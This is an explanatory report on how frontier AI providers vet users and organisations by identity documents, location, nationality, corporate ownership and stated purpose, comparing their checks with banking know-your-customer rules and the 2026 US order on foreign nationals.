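# How AI Providers Vet Users by Nationality, Affiliation and Research Purpose

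## What AI providers check before granting access, and why

Providers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, increasingly vet the people and organisations that want to use them. Depending on the company and the model, a provider may ask for a passport, block users in certain countries, check who owns a customer, or ask what the work is for. Many of these checks are the companies' own policy, but governments require some of them. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using two of them. Anthropic switched both off worldwide until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

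Providers of models that can find weaknesses in software or help plan laboratory experiments all face much the same choice. They can give everyone access and rely on the model to refuse dangerous requests, or they can check users first. Checks cost money, reduce users' privacy, and will turn away some people who mean no harm. Whether they also stop people who do mean harm depends on what the provider checks and when.

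### Where a provider can check

A closed model stays on servers that the provider or a partner controls. Users send it text and get answers back, and their access can end at any time. By contrast, anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody can vet its users.

The most direct way to get access is through an account on the provider's own website or app. Software developers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the model. The provider deals directly with both kinds of customer. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users should expect to be asked for a government photo ID, and perhaps a live selfie, when they try to use certain capabilities. Someone verifying for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

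Many businesses reach the same models through a cloud platform, and the provider then leaves part of the vetting to the platform's owner. On one Amazon service, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, Amazon sets the access criteria for each Claude model, and Anthropic's staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs it. Several Claude models are open to every customer of the service, while the restricted Mythos models require verification. AWS's *Request access to models* describes a form on which first-time users of Anthropic models give their company, website, industry and intended use. The form serves more as a record than as a way to screen customers, because Amazon grants access as soon as it is submitted, which leaves little time to weigh the answers. Customers who use the newer bedrock-mantle connection don't have to fill it in.

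Resellers are the weakest point in these checks. Some, such as OpenRouter, pass requests on to many models and disclose the route. Others sell access on their own credentials, don't disclose the route, and serve customers in countries the provider has blocked. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these "shadow APIs" and identify 17 of them, 15 run by individuals with no transparent identity. A provider can check such a reseller carefully and still know nothing about the person who typed the question.

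### The four kinds of check

An identity check establishes which real person or registered organisation holds an account, though this alone doesn't show whether they should have access. It makes the other checks harder to evade, because a banned user could otherwise come back under a new name. OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organisation, presumably for this reason.

A country check can test nationality (citizenship), residence (where someone lives) or location (where they are when they connect). Providers mostly use supported regions, the countries and territories where they permit use, which is a rule about place rather than citizenship. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* calls for an ID from a supported country but accepts residence permits as well as passports, so a person can pass without being a citizen of any supported country.

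An affiliation check covers the user's employer and often who owns it, while a purpose check covers what the user wants to do with the model. OpenAI may request information about an organisation's activities or intended use, and some providers vet users much more thoroughly in sensitive fields.

A person can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a Chinese citizen lives in Munich on a German residence permit and designs vaccines for a German company that is 60% owned by a parent company in Shanghai. Her location is no obstacle, and OpenAI accepts her permit. But Anthropic's rules exclude any organisation more than half owned by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, such as China, so her employer is excluded wherever its offices are. If she moves to a Munich university to do the same work, the ownership rule no longer blocks her. Under the June 2026 order, she would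 have lost access in either job, as would a German colleague, because the US government considers both foreign nationals. An American colleague at the company would have passed the order's nationality test, but Anthropic's ownership rule would still have excluded their employer.

Saying that a provider "blocks Chinese users" is therefore not very informative, because "Chinese users" could mean people in China, Chinese citizens anywhere, or staff of Chinese-owned firms.

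### Three reasons for vetting, and the checks they call for

Providers most readily cite misuse as their reason for vetting users, above all in biology and cybersecurity. They fear that a model will help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explains that developers can restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and uses, in addition to training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how they are used. Restricting access leaves an attacker fewer openings. Relying on refusals alone is difficult because much of this work is dual-use research. Someone looking for a flaw in a program may want to fix it or exploit it, and the request can read the same either way.

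This reason for vetting calls for a check on the user's purpose, backed by a check on their identity. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better access than attackers, describes how the two checks could work together. The defender would apply and, for higher levels of access, describe the intended use and name the staff who would have access. The developer or a third party would carry out due diligence and decide. Approved users would have to keep proving their identity with hardware security keys, and for the riskiest models might have to work at a secured terminal in a controlled facility. Trusted access programmes, which give vetted users more capable models or fewer refusals, follow a similar idea. Checking nationality adds little here, except where the feared attacker is a state.

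The second reason is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Checking a user's stated purpose is almost useless against distillation, because each request may look like ordinary office work and the copying only becomes visible when thousands of similar requests arrive from accounts that act together. Providers can respond better with identity checks that make fake accounts harder to create, information about whom customers work for, and monitoring across accounts. Anthropic accordingly tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said fraudsters exploited most. It argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's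 safeguards. That may well be right, but a company also has a commercial interest in not being copied, and would want these checks even if the copies were safe.

The third reason is to deny capability to rival states. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) defends the ownership rule that applied to the Munich company. It argues that companies controlled by a state like China can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they find these demands hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. If so, providers should check ownership to establish who controls an organisation, and also block use from the country itself.

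The argument is about the legal position of companies, so it does not justify screening individuals by nationality. Excluding a Chinese citizen at a German university requires the further premise that individuals are likely to pass on what they learn, willingly or under pressure, and that citizenship is a reasonable way to tell which ones will. That premise might hold for some people and some models, but it needs its own evidence.

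### How banks know their customers

Nearly everyone who writes about vetting AI users borrows from banking, where the practice goes by the name of "know your customer" (KYC). The worldwide standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the text as FATF's Caribbean counterpart publishes it, rules out anonymous accounts and gives banks four duties:

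- identify the customer, and verify the identity from reliable, independent sources
- find the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a corporate customer
- understand what the customer wants the account for
- keep watching transactions, to see whether they still fit what the bank knows about the customer

Every customer gets all four checks, but the bank does them more thoroughly when it judges the risk to be higher. FATF's examples of higher risk include customers who do not live in the country, ownership structures that look too complicated for the business, and links to countries under sanctions. In these cases the bank takes enhanced measures, which may include asking where the money came from and why the customer wants a particular transaction, requiring a senior manager's approval, and monitoring the account more closely. A low-risk customer, such as a listed company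 that already has to disclose its owners, can get lighter checks. If the bank cannot complete the checks, it must refuse the customer or end the relationship, and consider a report to the authorities.

According to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), guidance from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, a bank must identify each individual who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer, plus one person who runs it. Indirect holdings are added together, so someone with 20% through one company and 16⅔% through another is a beneficial owner with 36⅔%. The bank may accept what the customer's representative tells it without investigating the ownership structure itself, unless it knows of something that casts reasonable doubt on the answer. Since February 2026, it no longer has to repeat this identification each time an existing customer opens another account.

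People tend to overlook two features of this system when they apply it to AI. First, the 25% threshold determines whom the bank must identify and doesn't disqualify anyone, whereas crossing Anthropic's 50% threshold leads directly to exclusion. Second, FATF treats a connection to a risky country as a reason for closer scrutiny (sanctions law separately forbids some customers outright), whereas AI providers with a list of supported regions use it to admit or refuse users without that further step.

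Know-your-customer rules have also worked less well in banking than their frequent use as a model for AI might suggest. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recounts that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Customers then learned to split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, much as AI users can spread requests to a model over thousands of accounts. The paper also cites an estimate that compliance cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022.

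### From GPT-2 to KYC for computing power

AI companies were choosing who got their models before anyone talked about know-your-customer (KYC) checks for AI. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text. The company released only a much smaller version, for fear that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. That May, it said it was using "staged release", which meant publishing larger versions one at a time with pauses to study the effects, and "partnership-based sharing", which meant giving the two largest versions early to selected partners in AI and security research. Partnership-based sharing was a forerunner of vetting, since access depended on who the partners were and what they meant to do.

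OpenAI soon dropped the restriction, releasing the full GPT-2 model for anyone to download in November 2019. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats today's tiered access as a consolidation of what began with GPT-2. That seems fair, though OpenAI was delaying a publication then. The restricted models of 2026 stay on company servers, so the provider or a government can restrict access for as long as it wants.

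In October 2023, Egan and Heim explicitly proposed applying the banking model to cloud companies. The companies would vet customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, rather than people who use a finished one. The threshold would initially be near the amount used for GPT-4. At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who such customers were. Under the proposal, they would identify the customer and its beneficial owners, record the nationality of key people, ask in broad terms what the computing was for, and watch for use that did not match. They would also tell the government about customers with strong links to a country of concern. Egan and Heim argued against a blanket ban on Chinese customers, partly because the seller can later switch off cloud access, unlike an exported chip. They also conceded that a stated purpose is hard to verify when cloud companies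 promise not to look at customers' data.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the US Commerce Department proposed rules, under Executive Order 13984, that would make cloud providers vet their foreign users. By late 2026, providers had extended vetting well beyond model training and were applying identity, ownership and purpose checks to people who only wanted to use a finished model.

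### Checks that providers choose and checks that governments impose

Banks verify their customers because the law requires it, whereas Anthropic adopted its ownership rule by changing its own terms of service. This difference affects who can change the check and what happens when it goes wrong.

A provider that chooses to impose a check can try it on a few features first, make exceptions, or drop it. The provider can also be rather unaccountable. OpenAI tells customers that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it will not explain a decision further, though some procedures allow a retry or an appeal. RUSI asks who sets the tiers in such arrangements, what published criteria they use, and what recourse is open to people who don't qualify.

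A government can impose a check that the provider has no good way to carry out. The June order was based on nationality and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it saw no good way to comply more narrowly. A provider cannot waive such a check for a user it trusts, and a wrongly excluded user has to seek a remedy from the government.

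In practice, the legal and voluntary reasons for checking users overlap. Anthropic says it verifies identity to prevent abuse, enforce its own policies and meet legal obligations. RUSI points out that governments can later require what companies offer voluntarily, which gives providers some reason to build checks before they are ordered to.

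## How a provider establishes identity, location and nationality

Providers learn very little about a person who opens an account. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, people sign up with an email address, an IP address and a registration form, and nobody asks about their nationality. Cloud companies described a similar process when the US Commerce Department consulted them in 2021. They had no uniform set of data on new customers but normally required an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control arm. A provider that wants to know more has to infer it from the data a user leaves or ask for documents.

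### What each signal proves

Every request comes from an IP address, a number that identifies a connection to the internet, and commercial databases match these numbers to countries. The provider receives the address without having to ask the user for it. The address shows roughly where the connection enters the public internet, which is usually where the user is. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the user's location by relaying traffic through another country, and people in blocked countries can buy one cheaply.

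Location checks can also block honest users. In a forum post titled *Cannot access Google's Gemini API from a Cloudflare Worker*, developers in Melbourne reported that Google had refused their requests because their location was not supported, although Australia is on Google's list. Their program ran on Cloudflare, which has servers in many countries, so Google was probably checking the location of a server. In another post, *URGENT*, a British user named Apexcarefoundation reported that Google's AI Studio still refused access after they switched off their VPN, tried a mobile connection and checked the home address, date of birth and payment country on their account. They could not tell which signal had caused the refusal.

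A payment card also usually indicates a country, because the first digits of its number identify the bank that issued it. Google's *Verify your identity or payment info* explains that Google can place a temporary charge with a six-digit code, which the user then enters. This proves that the user can see the card's transactions, but the card may belong to someone else, such as an employer or parent. The bank may know its customer well, but it does not share its customer records with the AI company. None of these checks work for free accounts, which have no card.

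To check a phone number, OpenAI sends a code by text message or, in the 12 countries listed in its *Which countries do you support for WhatsApp phone verification?*, by WhatsApp. Entering the code shows that the user can receive messages at that number. The prefix shows where the number comes from, but people keep their numbers when they emigrate, and others rent numbers by the minute. Phone checks are more useful for making it expensive to open hundreds of accounts than for establishing where a user is.

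Providers can also ask users about themselves. Anthropic has people confirm that they are 18 or over when they set up a Claude account, according to its *Age assurance on Claude*. Such an answer doesn't prove that the user is telling the truth, but asking filters out people who are unwilling to lie and gives the provider grounds to close the account if the answer turns out to be false. A question about citizenship would also be more relevant than checks of IP addresses, cards or phone numbers, which have no direct connection with it.

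A government ID with a live selfie is much stronger evidence of identity. The user photographs a physical document, and software looks for signs of forgery and reads the details. The user then takes a selfie, which the software compares with the portrait on the document. If everything works, the provider knows that somebody who looks like the holder of an apparently genuine document was in front of a camera at that moment, but not who will use the account later.

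Most checks fail for mundane reasons, such as a blurry photo, an expired document or a name that doesn't match the account. Both Anthropic and OpenAI refuse photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, which makes forgery harder but excludes people whose driving licence exists only on their phone. Modern passports contain a chip holding data digitally signed by the issuing government. Many phones can read the chip, but the two companies' instructions mention only a camera, and a photograph of the passport page can't confirm the signature.

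A passport is the best evidence of citizenship that most people have. It shows that a state treated the holder as its citizen when it issued the document, but not whether the holder has a second citizenship. Immigration documents, such as residence permits and work cards, show that a state lets the holder live or work there, and many also list the holder's nationality. Their formats vary widely between countries, and the company doing the check has to recognise each one.

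### How often document and face checks fail

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states on its help pages how often its identity check rejects genuine users or accepts impostors. The closest public evidence comes from tests of similar products.

*A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies* (Fatima, Schuckers et al., 2024) tested five products on 3,991 volunteers. The products compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. Two showed no difference between demographic groups beyond the margin of error, but one of these rejected 10.5% (±4.5 points) of genuine users. A third product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others, and a fourth performed better for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants than for everyone else.

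If a popular AI service used the even-handed product to check a million legitimate users, it would still turn away about 105,000 of them (10.5%) on the first try, though retries would bring that number down. The volunteers were in the United States, so we can't tell from the results how well these products read a Kenyan or Vietnamese identity card.

The standard reference on how face recognition accuracy differs between countries is still *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2019. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. With good-quality photos from immigration applications, the algorithms most often mistook one person for another among West Africans, East Africans and East Asians, and least often among Eastern Europeans. The rate of these errors could differ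 between countries by a factor of 100. Some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matters. The rate of wrongful rejections varied much less, usually by a factor below three.

For an AI provider, a false match lets someone in with another person's ID. Software has improved a good deal since 2019, but if current products still have this pattern, a borrowed passport would be easier to use in some parts of the world than in others. Wrongful rejections would be spread more evenly.

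### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google require

OpenAI started first, in April 2025, with a process called Verified Organization. It unlocked OpenAI's advanced models for developers who showed a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). By November 2026, OpenAI required identity verification, business verification or both for certain products, features and models. The business review may include a search of official registration or tax records and a risk screening. Customers who fail keep their existing access, and approval for one product does not necessarily carry over to another. OpenAI also "occasionally" asks ordinary users for ID to confirm that they are eligible, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions.

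Separately from any ID check, OpenAI may block an account that uses its API, or offers it to others, outside the supported countries. In its verification instructions, OpenAI does not name the company that examines the documents or state how long the images are kept. A developer on OpenAI's forum identified the company as Persona, a US identity verification firm.

Anthropic names Persona as its partner. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic began asking some consumers for ID and selfies in April 2026, and that a privacy policy covering its Free, Pro and Max plans took effect on 8 July. Anthropic ties some requests to certain capabilities, but it may also ask during what it calls routine platform integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. These last two reasons are vague enough that few users could predict whether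 they will be asked.

Persona keeps the ID and selfie on its own systems. Anthropic's staff can view the records there, for example to decide an appeal, but the company says it does not copy the images or use them to train models. In an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic said Persona would delete the data in line with limits Anthropic had set. In the newer version, Anthropic says only that it decides how long to keep the data, and gives no figure. The earlier version also listed signing up from an unsupported location as a reason for banning someone after verification, so passing the ID check did not exempt a user from the country rule.

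Anthropic handles age differently. When it suspects a user is under 18, it sends them to another firm, Yoti, which can estimate age from a selfie without a document. Yoti deletes the images as soon as it has finished, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. This shows that a provider can check one fact about a user without anyone keeping a file on them.

Google asks for the least identification up front. To use AI Studio or the Gemini API, developers must be in a listed country, be at least 18 and have verified their age with Google. Google tells developers elsewhere to try the same API through Vertex AI, part of its cloud business, so the list doesn't restrict all access to Gemini. Unlike OpenAI's list, Google's omits Afghanistan. In a September 2026 forum thread, *Unable to access Google AI Studio due to incorrect region detection*, a free user who had lost access was advised to verify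 their age and phone number and turn on two-step sign-in.

Google may ask cloud customers for a photo ID and proof of their card, but only "on rare occasions", after suspicious activity on a billing account, according to Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information*. Google accepts scanned copies, which Anthropic and OpenAI reject. The customer's projects keep running during the check, but Google may suspend the account if the documents don't arrive in time. The check is meant to stop people paying with stolen cards, so a spy with a valid card would pass it easily.

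None of the three companies requires proof of citizenship in these general checks.

### Why an ID often doesn't settle nationality

A location check reveals little about nationality, because at most American providers a French tourist in Shanghai would fail it and a Chinese student in Paris would pass. Even specialists sometimes confuse nationality with birthplace. The R Street Institute argued against the June 2026 order by pointing out that nobody can "geofence a foreign-born engineer" in a San Francisco office. That is true, but the order would not have applied to a foreign-born engineer who had become an American citizen, since that person is not a foreign national.

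Many documents accepted for ID checks don't show citizenship. Most places issue driving licences to foreign residents, and some countries issue them national identity cards too. In a forum answer about *Google Cloud Billing Verification (Company Account)*, an Indian customer learns that Aadhaar, the country's biometric ID, is acceptable. India issues Aadhaar numbers to residents, including foreigners who have lived there long enough, and does not treat them as proof of citizenship.

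OpenAI's ID instructions can be confusing. They call for an ID issued by "your country's government", yet OpenAI also accepts residence permits, which are issued by a country other than the holder's own. In a thread called *Organization Verification Policy*, a developer asked OpenAI whether a Russian passport would disqualify someone who lived outside Russia. Another user replied that Russia was not a supported country for the API, that Persona had a category for Russian internal passports, and that the only way to find out was to try. OpenAI did not answer in the thread.

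Several groups of people would cause difficulties even if a provider insisted on passports:

- Dual citizens can show whichever passport suits the rule, and nothing on one need reveal the other. A provider also has to decide which citizenship counts. US export regulations go by the most recent citizenship or permanent residency.
- Permanent residents hold a foreign passport but may have many of the rights of citizens. US export law does not count lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons, so a provider applying that definition would need to see their green card instead.
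- Refugees often cannot renew the passport of the state they fled, and may put relatives at risk if they try. Many travel on a document from the country that took them in, which is not evidence of citizenship there.
- Stateless people have no nationality to prove. Where a passport would carry a country code for nationality, their travel documents can carry XXA, a code for statelessness, and software that expects a country may simply reject it.

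The tests produce the following results for an engineer who was born in Shanghai, became a Canadian citizen and gave up her Chinese nationality, lives in Tokyo, and works remotely for a software company in Chicago.

| Test | What it depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Born in China | No effect, since none of the rules discussed here uses birthplace |
| Nationality, under the June 2026 order | Citizen of Canada | Barred as a foreign national |
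| Country of ID, as at OpenAI | Canadian passport or Japanese residence card | Accepted |
| Residence | Lives in Japan | Would pass, because Japan is a supported country |
| Location | Connects from Tokyo | Passes, but fails while she visits her parents in Shanghai |
| Employer's headquarters | United States | Passes |

A provider that used birthplace as a stand-in for nationality, perhaps because it is printed in passports, would wrongly treat a Canadian citizen born in China as Chinese. If she worked for an American company and the provider relied on her employer instead, it would wrongly treat her as American. If she moved to Chicago and became a permanent resident, she would no longer be a foreign person under US export law, but she would still be a Canadian citizen and so, in ordinary language, a foreign national.

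### Why nationality is hard to enforce at scale

Restricting access by place is technically simpler than restricting it by citizenship, according to a sponsored post on the website of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. A platform with hundreds of millions of users cannot easily sort them by citizenship unless it knows who each one is. Anthropic could not sort its users this way in June 2026. Checking every account holder's passport would not fully solve the problem, because the account holder and the user are often different people.

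When a company signs up, one representative usually completes the check for the whole organisation, and hundreds of employees and contractors then share the access. The provider knows that the company is verified, but it may never learn that a request came from a Brazilian contractor. The company may hold its staff's nationalities in a personnel system that isn't connected to its other software.

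When customers use a model through a cloud platform or a reseller, the provider would depend on those companies to ask about nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its 2024 proposal that foreign resellers of American cloud services might not track who their customers are.

Software can also use a model without anyone typing. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that they might have to control API calls, models embedded in internal tools, autonomous agents, and any system that routes prompts or code to a restricted model. An agent has no nationality, so a rule could use the nationality of the person who started it, the engineer who wrote it or the colleague who reads its results, who may be citizens of three different countries. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper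 on governing AI models in use, adds that any customer check at this stage has to handle huge numbers of small requests, many generated by programs.

Earlier identity checks don't help much when a new rule depends on nationality. Anthropic accepted a driving licence as verification in April 2026, but that licence could not show in June whether its holder was American. Anthropic had also told users that it would use verification data only to confirm who they were, though it also says on the same page that the data serves "legal and safety obligations", which might cover a government order. Users who thought they were proving their name could fairly be surprised to be sorted by citizenship.

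To sort users by nationality properly, a provider would first need a precise rule on dual citizens, permanent residents, refugees and stateless people. It would then have to collect proof from everyone, including the citizens it meant to admit, because it couldn't otherwise tell Americans from people who falsely claim to be American. Many Americans don't have a passport, so the provider would also need to accept birth or naturalisation certificates and find another way to match them to a face.

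The provider would have to record the result of a nationality check for each person and set a date to repeat it, since people change citizenship. Business customers would have to give each employee a separate login and send that person's status with every request, and cloud platforms and resellers would have to do the same. An AI agent would need to have the same status as whoever was responsible for it. The provider would also need to apply the rule to its own staff, and to redirect refused requests to a permitted model so that customers' software didn't break. All of this is possible, and defence companies that handle controlled technology have parts of such a system. It would take far longer than an evening to build, and it still could not stop an approved user from forwarding an answer to a foreign colleague.

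### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

On 29 January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American companies that rent out servers to find out which of their customers were foreign and verify those customers' identities. The bureau argued that hackers abroad had been renting American servers to steal data and spy, then moving to new ones before investigators could trace them.

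Each cloud company would have had to run a customer identification programme that specified the documents and procedures for checking foreign customers and kept secure records of the results. It would also have had to make its foreign resellers verify their customers. Companies would have had to report to the government when they knew that a foreign person was using their servers to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The Commerce Secretary could also have restricted accounts for particular foreign persons, or for people in countries from which many attackers operated.

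The proposal did not cover people who only use a finished model, but it would have forced cloud companies to work out how to tell foreign users from American ones, a problem Anthropic faced in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* warned that treating the two groups differently would encourage attackers to pose as Americans, either by recruiting a real American to open the account or by inventing one with a US internet address. It said the rule would only inconvenience sophisticated state hackers. This is a serious objection to any check that only foreigners have to pass. The obvious remedy is to verify everyone, but that would cost much more.

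The bureau said companies could apply for an exemption if they showed good practices against abuse. The institute preferred this route, especially if companies worked together. In *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, Kelly and Saade later worked out how such a consortium might run, using techniques such as federated learning, which lets companies train a shared detection system without pooling their customers' data. Detecting suspicious behaviour in this way makes nationality less important.

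The proposal does not appear to have become binding. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the reports on AI training and the duties for resellers. The department could still revive the basic identification requirement, because it rests on an older order that Trump signed in January 2021.

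When the bureau did act on remote computing, in November 2026, it chose a different test. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. A data centre therefore has to find out who its customer's parent company is, but does not have to check the nationality of individual users.

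## Screening organisations by ownership, headquarters and affiliation

Companies are better documented than individuals. Almost every company appears in a public register, and listed companies must disclose their large shareholders. A provider can start from these records to check whether a customer is controlled from China or Russia. It must then decide which facts matter, because a company can be registered in one country, run from another and owned mostly by shareholders in a third.

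A company's registration, headquarters and ownership can be in different countries. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has its headquarters in Beijing and a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands, but it says global institutional investors hold about 60% of its shares. It would therefore count as Chinese under a headquarters test but probably not under a majority ownership test.

### Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025

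Anthropic already barred people and companies in unsupported regions, but some Chinese groups kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This "includes" any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. Because of the word "includes", majority ownership is only one example of control, and a smaller stake could also lead to exclusion if it let the holder run the company.

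Anthropic's main reason was the legal pressure that states like China can put on companies. It also feared that subsidiaries would build applications that ended up serving hostile militaries, or would copy its models through distillation. It also objected that they could use Claude to compete with technology companies from the United States and allied countries. This last reason concerns market competition, and it applies to harmless products as much as to dangerous ones.

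The rule covers some firms that few people think of as Chinese. Geely, a carmaker based in Hangzhou, owns more than three-quarters of Volvo Cars in Gothenburg. Anthropic's rule therefore excludes Volvo's Swedish engineers, unless the company has made an exception.

The ownership rule also covers owners from countries that have little to do with Anthropic's argument. In spring 2026, the list in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omitted China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran, but also Ethiopia, Mali and Nicaragua. It included Saudi Arabia and Turkmenistan, though neither is a democracy. A Dutch flower importer with an Ethiopian parent company would therefore lose access, while a subsidiary of a Turkmen state company would keep it. Anthropic may have legal or regulatory reasons for not operating in Ethiopia, but they don't explain why it should turn away an importer in the Netherlands.

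Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked for international firms in China, called the rule the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company. He expected a modest commercial effect, since US providers already faced barriers in the Chinese market and the groups concerned were choosing Chinese models, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). An Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", which suggests that protecting its own business wasn't the company's only motive. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups the rule could affect.

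Anthropic does not explain in the announcement how it finds out who owns a customer. The registration number an organisation gives during verification is enough to find it in a register, but many registers, including Delaware's, don't show shareholders.

### The policy in force since November 2026

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced a new version of its rules from 12 November and described most of the changes as clarifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) sets out how the regional restriction now applies to organisations. Claude is off limits to an entity if any one of these is true:

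- it is incorporated in an unsupported region
- it has its headquarters there
- people or organisations there own a majority of it
- people or organisations there control it

The 2025 announcement mentioned only companies as majority owners. The wording that EconoTimes reports also covers individuals, such as a businessman in Moscow who owns 80% of a software firm in Cyprus.

If Anthropic applied the incorporation test literally, it could exclude the holding companies that investors from all over the world register in the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, because its spring 2026 list names neither territory. Anthropic presumably doesn't mean to exclude every company incorporated there, and it may treat both territories as part of the United Kingdom.

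Russian media reported the November policy as a new ban. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), whose headline says Anthropic tightened its rules for Russian companies, calls the test of corporate control the key change but acknowledges that Anthropic describes it as a clarification. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's supported regions page and found them identical. The rule probably did not change, but Anthropic may have begun to enforce it more strictly. Kommersant reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to eliminate revenue from customers who broke the regional policy.

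The restriction also covers people who use Claude through other companies' products. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to customers of cloud platforms and authorised resellers, and to the end users of any product built on Claude. It forbids giving others access in breach of the regional policy, letting in anyone Anthropic has banned, and reselling Claude without permission. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, a business customer's users must follow the regional policy too. A London bank that builds an assistant on Claude would therefore break its contract by making the assistant available to its Shanghai office.

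### Whether Anthropic's rule covers nationality

The written rule restricts individual users by location. Meduza lists three groups who may not use Claude: people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees anywhere, and companies in which people or organisations from there hold a controlling stake. Nobody on this list is excluded because of their nationality. A Russian citizen in Yerevan may use Claude if they work for an Armenian company, and an American may not use it on holiday in Moscow. An Armenian in Yerevan who works for a company registered in Russia may not use it either, because the ban on organisations applies regardless of their employees' citizenship or location, according to Kommersant. It is unclear whether this employee could still use a private account at home.

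An owner's nationality might still matter. EconoTimes refers to people "there", meaning people located in unsupported regions, while Meduza refers to people "from" those regions, which could also include citizens who have moved away. A Chinese citizen who lives in California and owns all of her start-up could use Claude as a private individual. Her company may also use it if the test is where the owner lives, but not if the test is where she comes from. Anthropic's concern about control from abroad fits the residence test better.

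Some users say that Anthropic's practice differs from its written rule. Meduza reported in October 2026 that Claude users said they had lost their accounts after verification showed a Russian passport. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) collected mixed reports from people with Chinese passports. One user passed a review on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November. Others passed and kept using Claude.

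This pattern doesn't prove that Anthropic excludes people by nationality. Access from an unsupported region can trigger an identity check, so many people who had to show a passport may already have been under suspicion because of where they connected from. A reviewer might then treat a Chinese passport as further evidence that the user is in China. That inference would be weak, since many Chinese citizens live abroad, but it isn't the same as a rule against Chinese citizens. Some reviewers may also have misunderstood the policy. Anthropic had released no figures on checks or closures by 12 November, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

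### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's country rule is also based on location, but it has no ownership test. A Munich company with a parent in Shanghai is in a listed country, so this rule alone would not exclude it. OpenAI's business verification can include a risk screening, which might consider ownership.

Google's list likewise depends on where the developer is. A company that Anthropic turns away because of its owners may therefore be able to buy a comparable model from a competitor.

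OpenAI has instead begun to check the companies that give others access to its models. On 21 October 2026, it announced that third-party services which connect users directly to its models would need its approval from 20 November, according to EconoTimes. These include model routers, which send each request to one of many models, and AI gateways, which connect a company's software to several providers. Approved services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

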